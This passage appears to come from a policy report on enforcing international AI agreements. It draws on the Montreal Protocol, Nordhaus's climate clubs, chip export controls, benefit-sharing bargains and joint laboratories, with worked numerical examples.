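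Members of the Montreal Protocol also had to be willing to apply its trade restrictions. Barrett thinks they were, because buying CFCs from outsiders would have moved production abroad and undone their own cuts. The policy analyst Duncan Brack cites South Korea, which at first expanded its CFC production, then joined the protocol in 1992 when it faced losing Western markets. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

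The trade rules were only part of the reason the agreement worked. Richer members paid poorer ones for the cost of switching, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if no other country made the cuts, the United States would gain over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer cancers, at a cost of about $21 billion. The United States, the largest consumer, therefore had no temptation to defect. The penalties had to persuade only the countries with less to gain, and complying cost them little too.

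### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate change is a harder case because a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions, while most of the benefit goes to others. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) reasons that if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with 10% of the world economy bears only about $2.50 of it, and so will price its own emissions at only about that much. Countries can improve on this by forming a coalition, but the more members it has, the higher its carbon price, and the more each member saves by leaving. In his model, when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three members hold together without outside penalties.

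Nordhaus modelled a trade club whose members set a carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution was caused by producing them. A tariff only on the carbon in imports would do little, because many emissions come from things that countries hardly trade, such as electricity. He divided the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, and tried four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. He counted a club as stable if no group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

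In one of his examples, the United States is deciding whether to join when all the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. With no tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. The tariff therefore raises the net benefit of joining by about $52 billion, of which $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the penalty and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs to countries still outside. The tariff income would disappear if everyone joined, but the penalty for being the only outsider would remain.

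Participation depends on both the tariff and the carbon price:

| Carbon price per tonne | No tariff | Low tariff | High tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Nobody joins | 9 of 15 regions at 1% | All, from about 2% |
| $50 | Nobody joins | About 3 at 2%, with members changing | 13 at 6% |
| $100 | Nobody joins | Very few | About 4 at 9%, with members changing; not all even at 10% |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff penalty stays the same. In Nordhaus's model, each doubling of the price doubles the cuts and roughly quadruples their cost. At $25, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year before any trade effects. At $50 the cost is about $33 billion, still less than the $52 billion that a 4% tariff is worth in the example. At $100 it is about $131 billion, so the United States would stay out even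 if all the other rich countries had joined. Other countries stay out for similar reasons, which weakens the penalty because an outsider pays tariffs only on what it sells to members.

Nordhaus assumed that trade law would forbid outsiders to retaliate, which is optimistic for large countries. He also ruled out payments between members, which can make an agreement unstable. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can change the shares, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any such split can be overturned in the same way. His model assumes that climate damage grows steadily with emissions. He notes that if damage became catastrophic beyond some threshold, several different groups of countries might be able to keep the world below it, and membership could become unstable. Some fears about superintelligence involve such a threshold,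 since a single large enough training run anywhere might be catastrophic.

### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone having to punish them. Some legal scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that most violations come from vague treaty wording or a lack of money and skilled staff, so help works better than punishment.

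George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply because treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. The deeper the agreement, the more each state could gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore does not show that states would keep a deep one without penalties.

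The climate club fits the argument that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, since a tariff that draws full membership at a carbon price of $25 a ton hardly works at $100. The Montreal Protocol is a harder test, because it required deep cuts and states complied quite well. It had trade penalties, as the argument requires, but substitutes also made the cuts cheap. The penalty needed depends on how much a state would save by cheating, which can be small even when the required change is large. The argument is also hard to test in general, because researchers must guess what states would have done without the treaty.

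If Downs and colleagues are right, a few years of good behaviour under the US–China incident channel would show little about how either country would behave under a cap. Keeping to a cap could mean losing the lead in AI, which is a bigger sacrifice for a government than the embarrassment of reporting an accident.

### How far the lessons carry to AI

Nuclear sanctions worked best as a deterrent when one powerful country threatened many that depended on it. An AI agreement could use them in the same way against a middle-sized country that refused to join and rented out its data centres to firms avoiding a cap. Most countries have no frontier AI programme yet, so the threat would come early enough to deter them. The United States and China are in a different position because companies in both are already building frontier systems, and Miller found that sanctions rarely stop a programme once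 it is under way. Nor does either country rely on the other for protection, the way South Korea relied on the United States.

The penalized country might also retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, China raised its own on American goods to 125%, and both cut them within weeks. That episode suggests that each can hurt the other badly, but not for long without also hurting itself.

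A trade club struggles to attract members if a very large trading partner stays outside. In the ten-country example, suppose trade with one country is worth 8 instead of 1. If that country stays out and eight others have joined, the last country gets 8 − 3 = 5 by joining and 8 by staying out and trading with the large country, so it stays out. A club without either the United States or China would face this problem all over the world. If both joined, few other countries could bear the loss of trade from staying outside, but both would first have to want the agreement for their own reasons.

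Substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol easy to comply with, and American protection was a kind of substitute for a South Korean nuclear bomb. A country under an AI cap could keep using today's systems, but no company sells a safe replacement for AGI. Importers can also test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The Montreal parties considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Customs officers could not enforce a similar ban on products designed with a forbidden AI system, because a drug or car designed that way would look like any other.

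The biggest difference is probably how much a country could gain by breaking the agreement. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff cost the United States $15.6 billion a year, about 0.1% of its output in 2011. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, is about $68 billion a year. Revenue is not the same as a gain to the country, but a penalty the size of the climate club's clearly would not outweigh even the ordinary commercial value of frontier AI. A loss proportional to the one Lew estimated for Iran would cost today's United States more than $4 trillion a year. That might well outweigh the commercial value, but no group of countries has ever imposed a similar penalty on an economy as large as that of the United States or China. Iran also kept enriching uranium despite its losses.

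## Can access to chips and markets be used as a penalty?

Withholding chips would directly hit the defector's AI programme, whereas a tariff falls on exporters and consumers who mostly have nothing to do with AI. In the earlier formula, withholding chips would both lower G, the gain from a successful breach, and raise L, the loss from being caught. The size of each effect depends on how many chips the defector already has and on what the suppliers would lose by cutting it off.

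### Why chips can be withheld

Anyone with access to data, algorithms or a finished AI model can copy them at almost no cost, but somebody has to make and deliver each chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that big clusters of chips are hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms can make the chips.

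A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then prints the circuits on silicon using lithography machines. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that supply it with data.

The table's share for Taiwan's TSMC comes from *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Most of the rest of the table comes from a later post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In November 2026, Bloomberg still described Nvidia as the world's leading supplier of AI chips.

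| Step | Who controls it | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly American firms, above all Nvidia | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Making the processors | TSMC, with 90% of advanced AI chips in July 2024; Samsung and Intel are its main rivals | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |

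Every step in chip production is necessary, so a government that controls one can do a lot of damage alone, but how quickly depends on the step. If Taiwan stopped delivering chips, a buyer would notice at the next shipment. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, the buyer's existing factories would keep running and only its future ones would be affected.

This leverage is also lopsided, because the United States and its allies could use it against almost any country, but it is hard to see who would use it against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying American firms that broke a cap, but both rely on American military support. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that penalized only its own cheating.

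### What a cut-off does to a country that already has chips

An export ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves the old ones running. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and normally doubles its stock every year. If suppliers cut it off today, after six months it would still have 100,000 chips instead of about 141,000. After a year it would have half of what it would have had without the ban, and after three years an eighth. The MIRI team points out that chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the country would be somewhat worse off than this.

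This kind of penalty is severe over three years but mild over eight months, the length of A's secret project in the first example. A ban would not slow the project at all if A already had all the chips it needed, and a sensible cheater would stockpile them before starting. Chip denial is therefore much better at stopping a country from starting a frontier programme than at stopping a programme that is nearly finished. Miller found the same pattern in nuclear sanctions.

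Rented computing power is different because the owner can switch it off. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the 2026 estimate is right, cutting off all rentals then would immediately remove a quarter of that capacity. Governments that want to be able to cut off access as a penalty would do better to rent chips out than to sell them, although a customer that recognized the risk of being cut off would want to buy.

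### Denying chips to defectors and outsiders

The MIRI team has proposed an agreement that relies heavily on denying access to chips. The United States and China would be early members, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Members would stop work towards superintelligence and gather their advanced chips into declared clusters, where others could check how the chips were used. They would refuse to export chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and forbid their own citizens and firms to fund, host or assist banned research anywhere.

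If any country moved towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the agreement, members would first impose sanctions, then launch cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member could withdraw, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters, and it would face the same measures afterwards if it moved towards superintelligence.

The withdrawal rule is meant to deal with chips that a country already has. But a country that leaves in order to race has no reason to help dismantle its data centres, so the rule depends on the threat to seize or destroy them. Against a country with few chips, denying it more might be enough. The MIRI team expects that nobody outside a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make state-of-the-art AI chips. That seems right for the next few years, but the scheme works only if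 the United States and China, the two countries most tempted to race, have already agreed not to.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less drastic scheme based on safety rules. A group of states would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards. Each state would write the standards into its law and have its own regulator enforce them. One possible rule would require a licence to train any model using more than 10^24 computing operations, or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would certify each state, rather than its companies, after checking its laws and its ability to enforce them.

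Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to that state. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, already does something similar when it puts countries with weak money-laundering controls on a black or grey list.

Each member of an agreement would normally rather let others bear the cost of imposing penalties, so nobody imposes them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A state that didn't enforce them would lose its own certificate, so penalties would follow automatically unless members acted to stop them. Existing export control groups have a similar understanding, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

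Such a scheme can also collapse if a large member leaves. Suppose a typical country's AI exports are worth 10 to it and meeting the standards costs it 3. If certified states make up 60% of the world market, certification protects exports worth 6, so it is worthwhile. If a state with 35% of the market then leaves, certification protects only 2.5, which is less than the standards cost, and the remaining states do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's departure could lead others to leave, after which a weaker version of the scheme might survive, or none at all.

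Customs officers can't tell whether someone used forbidden AI to design a product, so the import ban would probably work best on AI services sold under their own name. The scheme also deliberately excludes states' military and intelligence AI. Trager and colleagues expect the first serious dangers to come from private companies and think military agreements will take longer. They may be right, but a government that wanted to get ahead in secret could exempt its project by classifying it as military or intelligence work.

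### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes combining control of the supply chain with a reward for countries that accept it. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones, by providing money or cheap access to models or computing capacity. Members would also coordinate export controls and protect their models from theft, to prevent outsiders from building dangerous systems.

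An intergovernmental body would set the standards, and states would implement them. The body's experts would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful states would also use their intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier AI hardware and software.

The more a country gets from the group, the more it can lose by being expelled. The kind of reward also matters, because a country can keep using chips and copied models after it leaves. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country defect and keep the assets.

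The plan works best if private firms do most of the development and governments regulate them honestly. He acknowledges that governments may instead regulate their national champions leniently or build systems themselves. He adds that the agreement would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and did not join.

The United States once drew up its own plan for conditional chip access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, President Biden's AI diffusion rule sorted all countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and everyone else. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*, so nobody knows whether countries would have changed their behaviour to get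 into a better group.

### American chip controls on China

The largest attempt to withhold AI chips began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China to keep its lead and limit China's military. China had not broken an AI agreement, and it cannot get the controls lifted by capping its AI development. The controls are therefore evidence of how well governments can deny chips, but they provide little evidence of whether the threat of denial would deter anyone.

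The controls have shifted. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Trump never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips. By November the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

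Few H200s reached mainland China even then, largely because Beijing didn't want them there. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

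Threatening to withhold Nvidia's H200 chips would be a weak penalty against China, because the Chinese government is already turning them away. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. In November, around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

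Beijing wanted to push its companies towards Chinese processors, and James reports that these were taking over the home market. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of controlling compute. A country that expects to lose its chip supply builds its own, even at a higher price, which makes the next threat less effective. The MIRI team nonetheless calls China's progress slow at each step of chip production. With imports restricted, Chinese chips could take over the home market without matching Nvidia's.

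### Smuggling and rented chips

Some companies have found ways around the controls. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Following up even a known suspect seems to take a long time. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

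Licensing has had gaps too. American officials approved a firm called New Matrix to buy H200s, but The New York Times found an empty building at its listed address near Beijing, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to a Chinese investment firm already under US restrictions.

The United States has required licences since 2023 for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips, which is often simpler than smuggling them.

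On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that gap by requiring foreign data centres to get American permission to receive advanced chips if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think chips sold there are more likely to end up in China. Barik reports that existing data centres have 90 days to get licences. It is too early to say how well the rule works.

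Chinese developers have kept making good models under the export controls. Business Standard describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Nobody can observe how far Chinese firms would have got with unlimited chips, so their progress doesn't show that chips matter little. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. His claim is unproven. If it is true, the controls leaked badly, but Chinese firms still needed American chips, so a ban without leaks would have hurt them.

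The existing controls would also make an agreement harder to enforce, because they reduce the penalty the United States could threaten. Suppose full access to American chips is worth 20 units to China and current rules already deny it 15 of them. Threatening a complete cut-off then adds a penalty of only 5. To add the other 15, the United States would have to start selling chips it now withholds, and China would have to believe the sales would continue as long as it complied. Those sales would also increase the stock of chips China could use if it later broke the agreement.

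### China's hold on rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

China has already restricted mineral exports in response to American trade measures. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers took this as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. In October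 it added more elements and claimed control, for the first time, over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long used the same method for semiconductors.

China suspended the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its mineral ban is on hold until 27 January. China never suspended the April licences, so it can still slow deliveries of particular metals.

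This counter-leverage makes China harder to punish, but it could also make an agreement fairer. Chip denial hardly threatens the United States, but losing rare earths does, so China would have some way to punish American cheating. The damage would fall more on car makers and weapons factories than on AI laboratories, so it would raise America's L without slowing a secret AI project much.

The trade truce is a small example of two rivals keeping a bargain because each can hurt the other. American officials complained in November that China was not fully keeping its promises, and China said the new remote-access rule violated understandings between the two countries. Yet China extended the suspension of its mineral ban about a week after the rule came out. In trade, however, both sides can quickly see a tariff or a delayed shipment, and a country that loses one dispute can recover in the next.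 In a race to AGI, a country might not detect a violation quickly or be able to recover from falling behind.

### Why the leverage may fade

Chip controls could weaken even if every government kept enforcing them. Once someone has shown that an AI capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models how this affects efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors. Each actor, whether a state, a company or a criminal group, compares the value of the capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, which leaves more actors that governments must stop from getting it. Stopping them may eventually cost more than governments can sustain.

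In a hypothetical example, a capability initially costs $800 million to reproduce. The cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number of actors who want the capability. Governments tolerate two of them having it and can spend $60 million a year on keeping it from the rest. They can monitor each actor separately for $5 million, or build a shared monitoring system for $20 million a year plus $1 million per actor.

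| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Cost of separate monitoring | Cost of shared monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | 3 | $5 million | $21 million |
| 1 | $400 million | 6 | $20 million | $24 million |
| 2 | $200 million | 12 | $50 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $100 million | 24 | $110 million | $42 million |
| 4 | $50 million | 48 | $230 million | $66 million |

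Separate monitoring exceeds the budget in year 3 and shared monitoring in year 4. If export controls double the cost of the capability, every row shifts one year later. In general, if costs halve every h years and controls multiply them by m, the controls delay the capability by h × log₂(m) years. Here, quadrupling the cost would delay it by two years, and even a tenfold increase would delay it by only a little over three.

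Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and restrictions on cloud access delay actors for a limited time, which governments can extend with enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Controls deter actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price, but a superpower that values it at hundreds of billions will continue even if the price rises tenfold.

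According to Sytsma, such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once: costs fall, demand outgrows the access that governments tolerate, and monitoring becomes too expensive. Governments can do little to stop hardware from improving, but they can influence the other two conditions by making a capability safe enough for more actors to have or by choosing cheaper ways to monitor.

Sytsma would use the time to build defences and to control whatever is needed to turn an AI capability into harm, which for a biological weapon might mean laboratory supplies. This is sensible for misuse by criminals or small states, but it helps much less against an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because there may be no scarce input to control.

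Falling compute requirements also weaken any cap defined by computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can reach the same capability with half the compute, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous systems. The MIRI team's agreement would let its governing body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless a council objected. With each tightening, members would have to give up more, and the rules would cover smaller, better hidden clusters.

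### What a cut-off costs the countries that impose it

Governments that ban chip exports give up sales, whereas members of Nordhaus's climate club earned money from tariffs on outsiders. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule wouldn't affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for chips.

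Both could be right, since Jefferies was estimating the business lost and Kress was counting on other buyers to replace it. A chip ban costs the seller little while chips are scarce but becomes expensive once supply catches up with demand. A cap on frontier AI could itself reduce demand by stopping members' largest training runs, so the seller might be punishing a defector when it most needed customers.

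The penalty would also cost some allies more than others. ASML and Japanese equipment makers would lose sales, while an American government would get most of the political credit. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that those governments have not gone as far as Washington would like. An agreement could compensate the countries that lose the most from enforcing the penalty.

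Governments may also hold back for diplomatic reasons. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Suppose cutting off A would cost B 5 in lost sales and 15 in retaliation. B should do it only if stopping A's project is worth more than 20 to B, or more than 40 if the cut-off has only a 50% chance of working. Trager and colleagues' automatic bans would help because a leader would have to break the law to spare a trading partner, and so couldn't quietly put off the decision.

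### When outsiders undercut members

Following safety rules costs money that firms in countries outside an agreement don't have to spend. The MIRI team worries that these firms could charge less, and that firms in current or prospective member countries would then lobby their governments to leave or not join. Researchers might also move to countries where the rules don't apply.

Suppose a firm in a member country can supply an AI service for 100, or for 110 with the required tests and security, while a firm outside the agreement charges 105. If members ban imports of the outsider's service, the member's firm keeps its customers in member countries but can still lose customers everywhere else. If those customers make up 40% of its sales, its complaints will be hard for its government to ignore.

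Chip denial could help with the remaining 40%. The MIRI team argues that without enough advanced chips, non-parties couldn't run existing top models at a competitive price. If older hardware raised the outsider's price from 105 to 130, the member's firm would have the advantage everywhere despite its safety costs. The import and export bans serve different purposes, so the scheme by Trager and colleagues is stronger with both. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that even a handful of countries could start the scheme, but a small group would protect only a small market.

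Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a company in a member country can run them on chips it already owns, without the outsider supplying any computing power. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models on national security grounds, according to Business Standard. A government could probably stop large cloud companies from offering a banned model and big firms from openly using it. It would have much more trouble stopping everyone else, and more of them would use the model the more it saved them.

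## Can shared benefits, deposits or joint ownership make staying in worth more than leaving?

A threat to cut off chips may deter a country from breaking an agreement, but it gives countries little reason to join one. Shared benefits can attract members and keep them, as long as a member that breaks the terms stops receiving them. Members could share AI systems, computing power or income. They could also pay deposits that a violator would forfeit, or build a jointly owned laboratory.

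Shared benefits can deter a member from cheating only if they are still to come. In the first example, state A would gain 60 if its hidden project succeeded and lose 20 if B caught it in time, so deterrence required a 75% chance of timely detection. Suppose the agreement also gives A the use of B's best AI models, worth 40 to A over the coming years. If B can switch off that access when it finds the project, A's loss rises to 60, and a 50% chance of detection is enough. Once A has received half of the benefit, its total loss if caught falls to 40, and the threshold rises to 60%. If B delivered the whole benefit on the day A signed, the threshold would be 75% again.

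Steady deliveries therefore deter better than a generous gift at signing. But if B can stop deliveries to punish A, B can also stop them for no good reason. So A has to believe that B will keep delivering even when B no longer needs A's restraint.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for a bargain that the leader in AI would keep out of self-interest. In their model, two states do AI research over many periods, and one is ahead. Each discovery brings income. One discovery will eventually produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic balance between the two states, but nobody knows in advance which one. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

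Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. The leader continues, and each time it discovers something new, it hands over an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends permanently and the race resumes. The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first and keeps that last discovery to itself. The laggard keeps receiving technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

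The paper is a draft its authors marked as preliminary. GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* lists it as a journal article but names no journal, and it may never have been peer reviewed.

### Why the gap matters

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs a state 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery by the front-runner has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. A discovery earns a state 0.9 per period if only that state has it, and 0.45 if both do. After the race, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The table shows the laggard's chances of winning under these numbers.

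| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Its chance of winning a race | Does the laggard accept the bargain? | Does the leader keep sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 12% | Yes | No |

The bargain works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, it would accept, but the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Sharing a discovery halves what the leader earns from it, and a laggard that far behind isn't enough of a threat to make that worthwhile.

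High stakes can make the bargain possible. If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no gap makes the bargain possible, because the leader never fears defeat enough to share.

The narrow window appears only when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. If accidents are damaging enough, the leader keeps sharing even with a distant laggard to prevent it from causing more accidents. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap. That is worrying because Anthropic's revenue suggests that ordinary AI is already very valuable. But nobody has measured these quantities for real countries, so the model can't show whether the gap between the United States and China is workable.

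The laggard also has to accept the loss it will suffer when the leader builds transformative AI. If the Chinese government expected that to bring permanent American dominance, it would put the loss far above 4, and would have to be much further behind before it agreed to stop. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research might be better for humanity.

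### Why cash can fail

Paying the laggard in cash is simpler than sharing knowledge, but can fail where sharing works. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Suppose the leader would stop paying once the laggard was five discoveries behind and no longer a threat. At four behind, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, which makes the laggard race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the laggard races from the start.

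Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader stops sharing. Cash payments can still work when discoveries are rare, since they would then continue for a long time. In some cases, cash works even where sharing knowledge does not.

Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the leader's technology without learning how it works, for example over the internet. The leader could easily switch off this access, so withdrawing it would be a useful penalty. But offering access seems to have the same weakness as offering cash, because the laggard's own abilities would not improve while the leader moved further ahead.

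### When one side can't check on the other

The bargain can hold even if the leader can't inspect the laggard. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the laggard causes an accident or openly uses what it has learned. In some cases the leader expects the laggard to cheat, so it never starts sharing. But if transformative AI is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research isn't worth the expense, because the laggard keeps receiving the leader's discoveries anyway. Stafford and Trager add that being able to cheat a little might make some laggards more willing to sign.

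In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on each of several fixed dates. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period and a handover is due every three periods, the chance that it finds nothing new between handovers is 0.6^3, or about 22%. A long run of bad luck could close the gap between them and leave the leader with nothing to hand over. The laggard couldn't tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating, and the deal would end.

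Each version removes monitoring for only one of the two states, so neither shows that the bargain would survive if both lacked it. Stafford and Trager also reached these results by computing examples rather than proving them in general.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to giving up that option for nothing. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the treaty, and the final text promised "the fullest possible exchange" of civil nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that this was a trade, because the United States didn't commit to helping every member and also helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the countries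 that had to give up the option of building a bomb. They are probably right, but many of those countries also wanted American protection, so the treaty doesn't show that technology alone would have been enough.

### What a departing member could take with it

Countries could also share benefits by producing them together. A joint laboratory gives its members a reason to stay if they would lose more by leaving than they could take with them.

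*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that have AI expertise but can't sustain frontier development alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Members would have guaranteed access to the shared models, and their licensing rights could depend on how much they contributed.

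Cost gives these countries a good reason to stay. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion, though they caution that the method behind such figures is unreliable. Ten equal partners would pay about $2.7 billion each. A country that left and wanted to keep up would have to pay the full $27 billion itself or depend on American or Chinese models.

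The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a plan for a European AI laboratory called CERN for AI, and hopes that RAISE, an EU research initiative, could become part of it. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. A follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the laboratory publish its safer models for anyone to download. It would license the weights of riskier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to approved firms. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only as a service.

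Only the service can be reliably switched off. A country that left would keep the published models, and its firms might keep copies of the licensed ones even if their contracts forbade it.

A host country that left might also keep some of the hardware by seizing the site on its own soil, as the Acheson-Lilienthal committee feared states might do with nuclear plants. Juijn and colleagues wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units in one to five locations. If five sites shared them equally, each would have 40,000, which they judged enough to match the training runs that leading companies were then planning.

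Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory for the United States and China that would merge the staff and intellectual property of two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. A country that left would lose the other side's researchers and money. But its own researchers would know the laboratory's methods, and it could probably keep its version of the current model and its half of the computing power.

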